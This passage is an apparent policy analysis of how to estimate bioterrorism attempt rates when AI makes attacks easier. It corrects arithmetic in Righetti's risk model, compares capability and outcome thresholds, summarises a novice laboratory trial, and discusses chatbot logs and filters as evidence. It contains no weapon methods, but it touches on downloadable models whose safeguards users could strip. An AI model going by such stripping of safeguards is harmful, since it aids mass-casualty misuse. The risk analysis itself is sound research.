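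Hidden attempts could explain part of this. If about one attempt in twelve lasts a year, and only those leave a public trace, 79 attempts would produce six or seven visible cases. That is still more than two, but a modeller could accept the gap if he believes that the authorities keep most plots quiet, as some experts told him they do with ricin plots.

The absence of an attack doesn't help to show whether the model's attempt rate is right. The model predicts 0.0081 successful releases a year, which gives a 78% chance of 30 years without one, so the absence of attacks is consistent with the model even if its attempt rate is far too high.

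### The result, and what AI adds

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each factor from its range. The median chance of an epidemic caused by a lone wolf was 0.15% a year, or about one every 670 years, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. Multiplying the factors' central values gives 0.16%, so a reader can roughly reproduce the median without the simulation.

He then assumes that a randomised trial finds AI help raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points, and that experts judge graduates working with an AI system able to produce a satisfactory attack plan. If developers added no safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise to about 1.0%, and the median number of deaths per year would rise from 2,000 to 14,000. An online summary of Righetti's report gives a smaller rise in the annual chance, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

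The trial would measure only one of the changes he makes to the model. He reasons that if AI can teach graduates, it would also help people with more or less training. He also assumes that more people would try once they knew their chances had improved, so he doubles the attempt rate for everyone except PhDs. The table shows how much of the increase comes from each change, using central values and applying the changes in the order listed.

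| Change to the model | Added to the annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.31 points |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.12 points |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.09 points |
| Attempt rates of graduates and others double | 0.45 points |
| Total | 0.97 points |

The effect that the trial would measure accounts for about a third of the added risk. Nearly half of the added risk would disappear if people tried no more often than before. Without any improvement in skill, doubling the attempt rate would add only 0.04 points, because so few of the extra attempts would succeed. Righetti also points out this interaction. In his simulations, raising only the laboratory success of graduates, to 10%, leaves the toll below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their attempt rate, to one per million,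 leaves it below 33,000. Doing both takes it above 100,000.

A second AI scenario, in which AI also helps someone find a more dangerous virus, keeps the same attempt rates and raises the median toll to 52,000. Because each success does more harm, the same error in the attempt rate produces a larger error in the estimated toll.

Another problem is that Righetti calls his death figures expected deaths, but they are medians of his simulations. Expected deaths are an average, which is far above the median when a few simulations have enormous tolls. Righetti assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale for most of his inputs, and the same shape fits his published medians and intervals fairly well. If the death figures follow that curve, the average would be about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it, an increase of about 50,000 instead of the 12,000 he reports.

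### Thirty-two plots or one

The largest error is in the opposite direction. In the main text, Righetti sets the rate for epidemic terrorism by analogy with presidential assassination plots, "of which there have been ~32 per 400M people-years". That is 0.08 per million people per year, which he rounds to 0.1.

In the appendix he starts from the same 32 plots since the Second World War and an average of about 175 million American adults. Over nearly 80 years, that is about 14 billion person-years, or one plot per 430 million. He correctly rounds this to one per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million people per year. In the main text he appears to have divided the total number of plots by the number of person-years per plot, which makes the rate about 32 times too high, or 40 times after rounding.

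The slip may have affected the rate he chose for graduates. The main text gives 0.01 per million from past CBRN cases and 0.1 from other violence, and his 0.03 is almost exactly their geometric mean. He doesn't say he calculated it this way, but if he did, the corrected assassination figure would lower the result to 0.005, a sixth of the published rate. His figure from past CBRN cases is also about three times too high, because its denominator doesn't match the population he names. Correcting both would give 0.003, a tenth of the published rate.

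The appendix ends with an even lower figure. Averaging the estimates from past incidents and from beliefs gives a one-in-a-billion chance per year that a given person makes an attempt, with a range from one in 50 million to one in five billion. This is 0.001 per million, one-thirtieth of the main text's rate for graduates, which is above the appendix's range. The appendix also gives a figure of one attempt every 25 years for 20 million potential attackers, but at one in a billion it would be one every 50 years.

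The importance of this depends on which rates a reader changes. The next table again uses central values and keeps the doubling in the AI scenario.

| Attempt rates | Attempts per year without AI | Epidemic per year without AI | Epidemic per year with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.6 | 0.16% | 1.14% | 0.97 points |
| One per billion for graduates and others, PhDs unchanged | 0.27 | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.16 points |
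| All three rates divided by 30 | 0.09 | 0.005% | 0.04% | 0.03 points |

The middle row is probably the best reading, because Righetti makes his appendix estimate with non-experts in mind and argues for the higher PhD rate separately. It hardly changes the risk without AI, most of which comes from PhDs, but it cuts the risk that AI adds to a sixth. It also implies eight attempts in 30 years, which is easier to reconcile with the two on record. The bottom row implies two or three attempts, which is close to the record but doesn't allow for unreported plots.

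The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only the assassination figure would make the danger look too small, and correcting only the averages would make it look too large. If the average increase is about 50,000 deaths a year at the published rates, the middle row reduces it to roughly 8,000, not far from the 12,000 in his abstract, and the bottom row reduces it to about 1,700.

### The reviewers' estimates

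Righetti asked 11 people to check his model in March and April 2025. Six were specialists, among them Gary Ackerman, who founded START's division for unconventional weapons, and Rocco Casagrande, whose consultancy Gryphon Scientific had assessed the risks of virus research. The other five were superforecasters. He advised them to spend about five hours and paid the specialists $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each. They gave a range for every factor, saw the result the model calculated from their ranges, and could then give a different final estimate. Afterwards they read one another's reasoning and could revise their answers.

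| Estimate | Righetti | Median reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic per year without AI | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| Epidemic per year with AI | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Deaths per year without AI | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Deaths per year with AI | 14,000 | 8,000 |

The six specialists were more sceptical than he was about how far AI would spread the necessary skills. He thinks it would raise the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000, whereas their median estimate was a rise from 75,000 to 350,000. But the superforecasters' range for the attempt rate among graduates was 0.01 to 1 per million per year, about three times as high as his.

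This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's argument before giving their own numbers, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. The forecasters in the larger survey answered without seeing his reasoning, and their typical rate for biology PhDs was about 30 times his. It is unclear whether the draft contained the mistaken assassination figure. If it did, the figure would have pulled the reviewers towards a higher rate, which may help explain why none of the published comments on the medians treats his attempt rates as too high.

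Individual answers also differed more than the medians suggest, and for some factors one reviewer's 90% range lay entirely above another's. Medians taken separately for each question can also be inconsistent with each other. For example, the specialists' median chance of an epidemic tripled in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median number of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

The model is still more useful than a single forecast of 0.15% would be, because Righetti published every factor and a web version that lets readers enter their own figures. Anybody can find the mistake about assassinations and see how it affects the result. Righetti describes the attempt rate as one of the weakest parts of the evidence and doubts that further research will narrow the estimate much, though he thinks governments with access to private records could do better.

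### Counting actors and attempts separately

In a method that the French non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues treat the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes as separate factors. Righetti uses one factor for whether a person tries at all, and includes repeated attempts in the chance of laboratory success.

His example of persistence shows the difference. Of ten people working on a weapon, eight stop after one month and two work for three months. One month allows one try and a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three tries and a 50% chance. The expected number of successes is 8 × 10% + 2 × 50%, or 1.8. If an AI system sped up the work so that everybody could fit three tries into the first month, all ten would have a 50% chance, and the expected number of successes would be five.

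In his model the number of attempts stays at ten, and AI only raises the chance of success. If a modeller counts tries, as Murray and colleagues do, the number of tries rises from 14 to 30, and the chance of success per try rises only from 13% to 17%. Both calculations give five successes. A developer who tested only whether AI improves a single try would see a small gain in the second version and miss most of the danger.

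Separate factors make this visible, and they suit attackers who can easily repeat a method, such as hackers. But they require two estimates when there is barely enough evidence for one, and nobody has counted how many times a single plotter tries to cause an epidemic. Righetti's single factor is therefore easier to defend for biological weapons, provided that laboratory studies of success give participants enough time to fail and start again.

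### Declining to give a figure

Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. For biological weapons, they decline to give a figure for attempts, and their July 2026 paper only identifies which evidence is missing. Murray and colleagues had anticipated this gap.

Nobody has a reliable count of attempted hacks, but modellers can estimate the harm from cybercrime without one. They start from the total damage, about $500 billion a year, and divide it among different kinds of attacker. If AI led to 10% more attacks that succeeded as often and did as much damage as before, the annual harm would rise by about $50 billion, whatever the original number of attacks. An engineered epidemic has never happened, so modellers have no total to scale up. They have to estimate the harm from the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds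 and the damage a success would do.

They also add a multiplier for how a company releases a model. It is one for access through a public online service, less for restricted access, and can be more if anyone can download the model, since users could then remove its safeguards. Righetti has no such multiplier because he estimates the risk before any safeguards. The multiplier matters as much for attempts as for success, because a novice who wants to misuse a model may never get the chance if only vetted laboratories can use it.

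There is a good argument for leaving the attempt rate out of a common standard. The number would carry more authority than the evidence justifies, and companies would have an interest in arguing it down. One misplaced figure could then decide how every developer treats its models, as the 32 plots might have done if a regulator had copied Righetti's rate. Publishing a range would meet part of this objection, and a range of 0.09 to 2.6 attempts a year is more useful to a regulator than no figure. Anterola and colleagues accept this kind of uncertainty for cybercrime, describing their own success chances, attack volumes and release multipliers as illustrative.

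### Why developers leave the rate out

Anterola and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 company policies it examined. They class OpenAI's cyber thresholds as capability-based and Google DeepMind's threshold, which refers to expected harm, as outcome-based. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber operations without reaching Google DeepMind's.

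Developers have some good reasons to leave the attempt rate out. They can test capability themselves, repeat the tests for each new model, and let outsiders check the results. They have no special insight into attempts, since intelligence agencies and police forces hold most of the evidence. The rate is also the same for every company, so it doesn't affect which of two models is more dangerous. A capability threshold also prevents a company from justifying weaker safeguards by assuming that hardly anybody will try.

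The drawback is that nobody can say whether the threshold is in the right place. In Righetti's model, an improvement of ten percentage points in laboratory success raises a graduate's overall chance of a successful release from 0.26% to 2.86%. If a release has a one-in-five chance of becoming an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, the improvement adds 13,000 expected deaths per attempt by a graduate.

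Suppose a developer sets a hypothetical limit of 1,000 added deaths a year from this group. Its threshold meets that limit only if graduates make fewer than one attempt every 13 years. At his published rate, they make 0.6 attempts a year, which adds 7,800 deaths a year. At the rate in his appendix, they make one attempt every 50 years, which adds an average of 260 deaths a year. The same trial result would therefore justify holding a model back at the published rate and releasing it at the appendix rate.

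Righetti argues that his first AI scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm because it adds 12,000 deaths a year, and the definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. If all his attempt rates were 30 times lower, the scenario would add 400 deaths a year and would not meet the definition. But the definition doesn't say how often the harm must occur, so it could also cover any epidemic in his model, however rare.

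A developer could keep its capability threshold and still publish the attempt rate it assumes, by stating the harm it tolerates and the number of attempts a year above which the threshold would be too lax. Governments that hold closed case files could then tell the developer whether that assumption was badly wrong, without revealing any cases.

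## Whether the past rate holds if AI makes attacks easier

Historical attempt rates come from a period when CBRN weapons were hard to make. If that difficulty has kept people from trying, a capable AI system could raise N, the number of attempts, as well as P, the chance that each one succeeds. Holding N at its historical value would then underestimate the danger, even with a perfect count of past cases.

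The case for a rising rate has four premises:

1. Some people want to kill large numbers of people indiscriminately.
2. Difficulty is what turns most of them away from trying.
3. AI makes such attacks easier.
4. When attacks become easier, people who had held back will notice and try.

If all four conditions hold, both the number of attempts (N) and the probability of success (P) rise. If difficulty was never the main obstacle to attempts, N stays roughly the same and only P rises.

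### Who wants indiscriminate mass death

The first premise is false of most terrorists. Many want attention for a cause, and a bomb is an easier way to get it. Others have idiosyncratic motives, such as a grudge or a delusion, and tend to attack individuals. *Going Viral*, a 2022 article on COVID-19 and bioterrorism in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, attributes about 17% of recorded bioterrorism incidents to idiosyncratic motives.

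Contagious weapons have particular drawbacks for anyone with a constituency. Their users can't aim them or choose when they take effect, and Olvera adds that a group would give the plan away by vaccinating its own people first. Groups that live among a population also depend on it for recruits, money and legitimacy, so killing at random would lose them support.

COVID-19 provided a rough test, because it showed extremists everywhere what a contagious disease can do. In March 2020, Islamic State's weekly newspaper urged supporters to strike while their enemies were weak, and al-Qaeda told Muslims that the disease had spread among them because of their laxity in religion. Some extremists talked of spreading the virus deliberately, which takes no laboratory. But the RAND study *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* (Parachini and Gunaratna, 2022) judged it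 unlikely, though not impossible, that Islamic State or al-Qaeda would pursue biological weapons. *Going Viral* similarly says the pandemic "probably has not moved the needle much". It expects the pandemic to have encouraged apocalyptic cults, some radical environmentalists and parts of the extreme right, and to have discouraged most other groups.

Both assessments date from 2022, and plots can take years to come to light. The pandemic also changed how much damage people thought a disease could do, without making one easier to engineer. It is therefore evidence about whether terrorists want such a weapon, but not much evidence about what they would do if they could make one. Parachini and Gunaratna based their reassurance on the difficulty of biological weapons and the availability of easier alternatives, so part of it would disappear if AI removed the difficulty.

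A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls biological weapons impractical for most terrorists, but makes an exception for apocalyptic groups. R.I.S.E. and Aum Shinrikyo were both apocalyptic groups. Righetti cites 2018 work by Émile Torres that found online communities that discussed using pathogens and accepted the collateral damage. Righetti also lists doomsday cults, eco-terrorism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence, as things that might motivate someone to cause an epidemic.

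So the premise holds for a few people, and nobody knows how many. The argument can still hold, because the attempt rate for an engineered epidemic depends on those few. If 99 terrorists in 100 would never release a contagious disease, the behaviour of those 99 barely affects N for that weapon.

### Whether difficulty is what stops them

Supporters of the second premise point to people who might have used biological weapons if doing so had been easier. Righetti reports that experts named Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995.

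Aum's leaders clearly had the intent, since the group tried bacteria first and turned to sarin after its biological attacks failed. Aum is still a poor example of suppressed intent, because difficulty didn't stop it from trying. An easier method would have raised its chance of success, but the number of programmes would still have been one. Kaczynski never tried biology, so he would be a better example of a missing attempt, but the evidence about him is weaker. He wanted to bring down industrial society, which might have made an epidemic attractive, yet he mostly sent bombs to individuals he had picked, and nobody can check what he would have done with a modern laboratory.

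Difficulty does seem to deter some people. Righetti recounts, citing the 9/11 Commission, that al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan to use several aircraft as weapons because of its scale and complexity. He also cites research by Ackerman and Pinson that found lone actors usually choose simpler plots. But al-Qaeda's leaders eventually went ahead, and lone actors may choose simple plots either because they gave up on mass death or because they never wanted it.

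Even if AI removed the technical obstacle, others would remain. *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a comparison of al-Qaeda's and Islamic State's programmes, proposes that a group uses CBRN weapons only if its leaders choose to, it can get the materials, and it has the technical skill. An AI system helps most with skill and perhaps a little with materials, but the leaders would still have to choose to use the weapons.

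People with both training and extreme beliefs often don't attack. The political scientist Thomas Hegghammer found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to take part in a plot at home. These fighters had risked their lives for the cause and learned to use weapons, so lack of skill can't explain why the rest didn't join plots at home. They may have wanted to fight in a war but not to kill civilians in their own country.

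Making information easier to get has not reliably raised the number of attempted attacks. Published instructions for weapons have become far easier to find since the 1990s, while START's yearly count of CBRN events has fallen since about 2000. Bomb-making manuals have also circulated for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks. Making the whole task easier could still have an effect, since a manual leaves the reader to get the materials, do the work and fix whatever goes wrong.

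Olvera makes the stronger objection that AI also helps people plan bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks. An attacker compares weapons, so a gain that applies to all of them leaves the choice unchanged. Even a gain for biological weapons alone may not change it. In an invented example, a bomb gives an attacker a 40% chance of getting the publicity he wants and an engineered virus gives him 1%. If AI made the virus ten times as likely to succeed and did nothing for the bomb, the bomb would still be four times as likely to succeed as the virus.

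A terrorist who wants to kill 100,000 people, however, has practically no chance of doing so with a bomb. The virus was already his best option at a 1% chance of success, and at 10% it may become worth the trouble. Substitution therefore protects against most terrorists but hardly at all against the few who want to kill that many people.

Olvera also describes ways the comparison could change for more people. Automated laboratories could reduce the competence an attacker needs. Large economic shifts could leave more people disgruntled enough to consider an attack, which would raise N without making any weapon easier to build.

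### Real ease and believed ease

The number of attempts (N) depends on how easy people believe an attack is, while the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) depends on how easy it actually is. Perceived and actual ease can change independently, and the evidence on AI mostly concerns actual ease.

The best public experiment is the Active Site trial whose outcome forecasters had tried to predict. It is described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), on which Righetti was a senior author. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus. A random half could use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests. The other half had only the internet. Nobody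 taught either group how to do the work.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.25 to 2.6, which includes a doubling.

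Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis is weaker evidence than one planned beforehand, but it is consistent with a modest gain.

The trial leaves out much of what makes an attack hard, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and had no reason to hide. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. The evidence on the third premise therefore shows that those models made a difficult task slightly easier at most.

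Like any trial of recruited volunteers, this one provides no evidence for the fourth. But its survey of participants does show that people can misjudge how much AI helps. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. We don't know whether would-be attackers resemble the volunteers in this respect, but if they do, those who have never used AI for laboratory work may overrate it most.

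If AI made attacks seem easier without making them easier, the number of attempts (N) would rise and the chance that each one succeeds (P) would fall. Most of the new attackers would fail, and the expected death toll from the weapon itself would hardly change. Some of them might still switch to a knife or a bomb, and the police would have more plots to find. If AI did make attacks easier but nobody noticed, N would stay the same and P would rise.

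Publicity directly affects what potential attackers believe. A company that announces that its model can help novices make weapons warns governments but also informs potential attackers. Such warnings don't always tempt people. Asahara, for example, thought American officials were exaggerating bioterrorism to waste his time. Still, a modeller can't assume that N depends on trial results that few attackers will ever read.

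### How much attempts might rise

How much the rate of attempts changes matters more than whether it changes. The invented example at the start of this report assumes one attempt every ten years, a 0.5% chance of success and 100,000 deaths per success, or 50 expected deaths a year. If AI made success ten times as likely, expected deaths would rise to 500 a year at the same rate of attempts, and would rise further in proportion to any increase in that rate.

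| Attempts rise by a factor of | Attempts per year | Success chance | Expected deaths per year | Increase in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% | 500 | 10 times |
| 3.2 | 0.32 | 5% | 1,600 | 32 times |
| 10 | 1 | 5% | 5,000 | 100 times |

The three rows follow one formula. If the success chance rises by a factor s, and attempts rise by s raised to the power e, expected harm rises by

s × s^e = s^(1+e)

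Economists call e an *elasticity*. It is 0 if attackers ignore the change, 0.5 in the middle row (3.2 is roughly the square root of 10), and 1 if attempts rise in proportion to success.

The formula changes where a threshold should be. The regulator in the example tolerates 100 deaths a year, so harm can double before it reaches the limit. If e is 0, a model can double attackers' chance of success. If e is 0.5, it can multiply that chance by only 1.6, and if e is 1, by only 1.4. A threshold set at a doubling of success, with no allowance for new attempts, would let harm exceed the limit in the last two cases.

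Righetti assumed a fairly weak response. He doubled the rate for science graduates alongside an elevenfold rise in their laboratory success, which makes e about 0.3. It is also about 0.3 for people without a degree, and 0 for biology PhDs, whose rate he left unchanged.

That doubling is hard to interpret because his starting rate already includes some people whom difficulty held back. He based the rate partly on people who would have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to, so doubling it for the AI scenario counts some of them twice. A modeller who starts from actual pursuits, such as the 13 individuals in START's record, leaves these people out and so has reason to assume a larger rise.

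The value of e can't stay the same for every improvement, because attempts can't exceed the number of people who want to make them. If only a few people in the world want to, the number of attempts will level off however easy the weapon becomes. Before that point, the number may stay flat for a long time and then jump.

### Attackers who choose

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain why the response could be uneven. Like the committee that reviewed the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, they object to assigning fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices, because terrorists study their options and act on what they learn.

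One of their examples is an attacker who goes ahead only if the chance of success that day is at least some minimum. A patient attacker sets the minimum high and waits. His success rate and the number of attempts he makes then depend as much on his patience as on the difficulty of the attack.

As a hypothetical example of how this affects an estimate of AI risk, suppose an attacker's chance of success varies evenly between 0% and 20% from one opportunity to the next, and that AI doubles it each time, giving a range of 0% to 40%.

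| Lowest chance the attacker accepts | Attempts per 100 opportunities, without AI | With AI | Average success per attempt, without AI | With AI | Successes per 100 opportunities, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100 | 100 | 10% | 20% | 10 | 20 |
| 15% | 25 | 63 | 17.5% | 27.5% | 4 | 17 |
| 25% | 0 | 38 | None made | 32.5% | 0 | 12 |

The attacker in the top row tries regardless, like a participant in a laboratory trial, and AI doubles his successes. For the one who insists on 15%, success per attempt rises by only about half, but he tries two and a half times as often, so his successes nearly quadruple. The attacker in the bottom row has never tried, so a modeller who relied on his record, however long, would give him a rate of zero until AI made the attack good enough for him. This is the most worrying form of the suppressed-intent argument, and past attempt rates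 can't rule it out.

Better information can also discourage attackers. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. If he can't investigate further, he will certainly try B. If he can find out in advance whether each plan would work, he gives up when neither would, which happens 28% of the time. An AI system that told a would-be attacker his plan would fail might have this effect.

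Brown and Cox say the risk to the defender is lowest in this case, which is true of attempted attacks but not of successful ones. The informed attacker goes ahead only with a plan that works, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. If the defences are the same, the number of attempts (N) falls by more than a quarter while expected harm rises by a fifth. A fall in attempts after the release of a new model would therefore not prove that the model was safe.

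In another example, past success rates make the less effective type of attack look more dangerous. The defender's records show that type A attacks succeed 46% of the time and type B only 11%, because well-trained attackers have nearly always used A. Well-trained attackers succeed 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, and ordinary attackers succeed 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. If the defender makes A harder, attackers switch to B, which already gave them a better chance of success.

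These numbers are also invented, but the record of biological attacks may have the same flaw. Most recorded plots with biological agents involve people with little training, who usually choose ricin and usually fail. Their failure rate reflects the kind of people who chose the method. If AI persuaded attackers with more skill that biological weapons were worth trying, the past success rate would be too low for them even if AI gave them no practical help.

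Published estimates can also influence attackers. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who avoids the attack experts rank as most likely, which makes the ranking wrong. They also imagine one who is unsure what to do and picks the attack experts rank as most likely to succeed, which makes almost any ranking come true. In a reply to a critic, they say that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. They recommend planning for a range of possible attack probabilities instead of one best guess.

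The examples assume careful, well-informed attackers, and Aum's leaders were neither careful nor well informed. The examples prove that the number of attempts can change sharply as attacks become easier, but they give no evidence of how often real attackers behave this way. The objection is still a problem for any model that treats N as fixed.

### Imitation and wars

Attackers also respond to one another. Righetti mentions that an outside event, such as heavy media coverage of a dangerous new virus, might set off several attempts at once, and that someone might choose an epidemic because it is unprecedented and would shock people. Such clustering makes the rate depend on events that haven't happened yet.

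Imitation could multiply the number of attempts. If each attempt inspires another 0.5 attempts on average, each original attempt leads to two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If a spectacular success raised that average to 0.8, each would lead to five. These averages are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones for engineered epidemics because there has been no success to imitate. The nearest precedent, the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, is mildly reassuring because, despite worldwide publicity, no other non-state group has since killed as many people with a nerve agent.

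War also leads to imitation, because it spreads skills. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang's *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines whether civil wars, proxy wars and wars between lesser powers make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous as AI improves. It uses the same three-part harm formula and rates each part on a verbal scale that British intelligence analysts use.

| Way in which harm could rise | Attempt rate now | Attempt rate as AI advances |
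|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills out of war zones | Increase unlikely | Increase unlikely |
| AI helps people plan attacks | Increase a realistic possibility | Increase likely or probable |
| AI helps armed groups work together | No separate estimate | Increase a realistic possibility |

Kempkey and colleagues stress that they use these phrases to express their confidence that a rate would rise, not the size of the increase. A "likely" increase could be 2% or tenfold, so a modeller can't derive a value of e from the table. They are least confident about cooperation between groups, which has no precedent to judge by.

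Their judgements on skills and planning don't fit together well. They think war-zone skills would leave the attempt rate unchanged because better execution doesn't create motivation, but they expect AI planning help to raise it by letting people who previously lacked the knowledge attempt attacks. Both make an attack easier for someone who already wants to carry it out, so if that leads to new attempts in one case, it should in the other.

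Drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels show how fast attempts with a particular weapon can grow. They rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, then reached 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. Reports that cartel members had gone to Ukraine for drone training came later, so the training can't explain the growth. The cartels were already extremely violent, and most likely they adopted a cheap new tool for the same purposes as before.

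Attackers can switch weapons, so N for one weapon can rise nearly fiftyfold, as it did for drones in Mexico, even if the number of violent people stays the same. That should worry modellers. However, a drone suits a cartel's aims because it can hit a chosen rival, while an epidemic suits almost no one's. The Mexican figures are therefore a better guide to chemical attacks, which a user can aim, than to attacks with contagious diseases.

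### Plots that used chatbots

By 2025 some attackers had begun to use chatbots. A survey by Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber lists several attacks that year in which AI tools played a part in planning, including the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, the truck attack on a New Orleans crowd, and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California.

The attacks in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and New Orleans did not involve CBRN weapons, so they add nothing to the count of attempts. The attackers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs killed only themselves, and the New Orleans attacker killed 14 people with a vehicle. Broekaert and Webber found little evidence that AI had made the attacks they studied more successful. In a September 2025 review that Kempkey and colleagues also cite, David Wells called terrorists' use of generative AI "ad hoc and experimental". He found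 no public case in which it had given them a capability that would have been hard to get otherwise.

The Palm Springs case is the most relevant to suppressed intent. Righetti cites it as an example of extremists with ideas such as anti-natalism experimenting with AI. The bomber was one of the few people whose beliefs might justify an epidemic, yet he built a bomb even though he had a chatbot. This fits the view that even such people stick to familiar weapons because the alternatives are too difficult or less convenient, but one case can't show what he would have done with a much more capable system.

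The number of plots involving chatbots can rise simply because more people use chatbots. Suppose there are 20 plots a year, and the share of the population using chatbots grows from 5% to 50%. If plotters use chatbots at the same rate as everyone else, the number of plots involving a chatbot rises from one to ten, even though the total is still 20. Broekaert and Webber's survey has a headline about a surge in terrorists' use of AI, and wider chatbot use could explain much of that surge. To show that AI raises N, researchers would need to find a rise in the total number of plots, or cases in which someone gave up a plan for lack of help and returned to it when AI provided that help.

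Europe's figures for 2024 show no shift in methods. Europol, the European Union's police agency, recorded 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, eight stabbings and six shootings, and found that generative AI was being used for propaganda and hate speech.

A chatbot might increase attempts even if it provided no better information than a manual. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a plotter who needs advice from another person risks exposure every time he asks, as the founders of R.I.S.E. did when they recruited. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions as a mentor would, without the risk that a human mentor would report him to the police. Someone afraid of informants might therefore pursue a plot he would otherwise have dropped.

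### What AI companies' records could add

When a plotter consults a commercial chatbot, the company that runs it can keep the conversation. Companies therefore hold evidence about the early, abandoned attempts that START's record mostly misses. A person who asks detailed questions about a pathogen for a week and then loses interest would appear in a company's logs but not in a court file.

A raw count of suspicious users would greatly overstate the attempt rate, though. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 100 of whom are seriously planning an attack, and an automated filter catches 90% of the planners and flags one innocent user in 10,000. The filter would flag 90 planners and about 50,000 others, so fewer than one flagged user in 500 would be a real case. Nearly all the rest would be students, novelists, worried parents and people testing the filter. The anthrax hoaxes posed the same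 problem on a far smaller scale.

The count becomes useful if people review the flagged conversations against a fixed standard. Righetti's threshold of a month's sustained effort would be a natural choice, since a company can see whether the same user keeps returning. The company could then publish how many users met the standard, how many cases it referred to the police and how many the police confirmed, without describing any case. The share of referrals that the police confirmed would show how much to discount the number of users who met the standard.

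Records of this kind could also test the fourth premise, which the historical record can't do. If serious requests for help with biological weapons jumped after the release of a much more capable model, and the filter, the review standard and the number of users had stayed the same, attempts probably increase when attacks get easier. If requests stayed flat across several releases, e is probably small. The comparison would measure believed ease as well as real ease, since users would have heard about the new model before trying it, but N depends on how easy people believe an attack is.

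Early evidence matters because public cases accumulate slowly. In the earlier table's worst case, attempts rose from one per decade to one a year. At that rate, if every attempt became public, there would be only a 5% chance of three years without one, so observers would soon know whether the rate had risen that far. If one attempt in ten became public, the chance would be 74%, and observers would learn almost nothing from three quiet years. A company that detected most serious attempts on its own service would be close to the first situation.

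The logs don't cover people who run a downloadable model on their own computers, which a careful plotter would have good reason to do. A user refused by one company may go to another, and would be counted twice unless the companies shared their records. Sharing raises privacy problems, but the overlap between the companies' lists would help to estimate how many cases both had missed, as it does with two independent databases. Each company also has an interest in the result, since a low number makes its product look safe and a high one makes its monitoring look good. An outside auditor would have to apply the same standard to every company before anyone could add the figures together.
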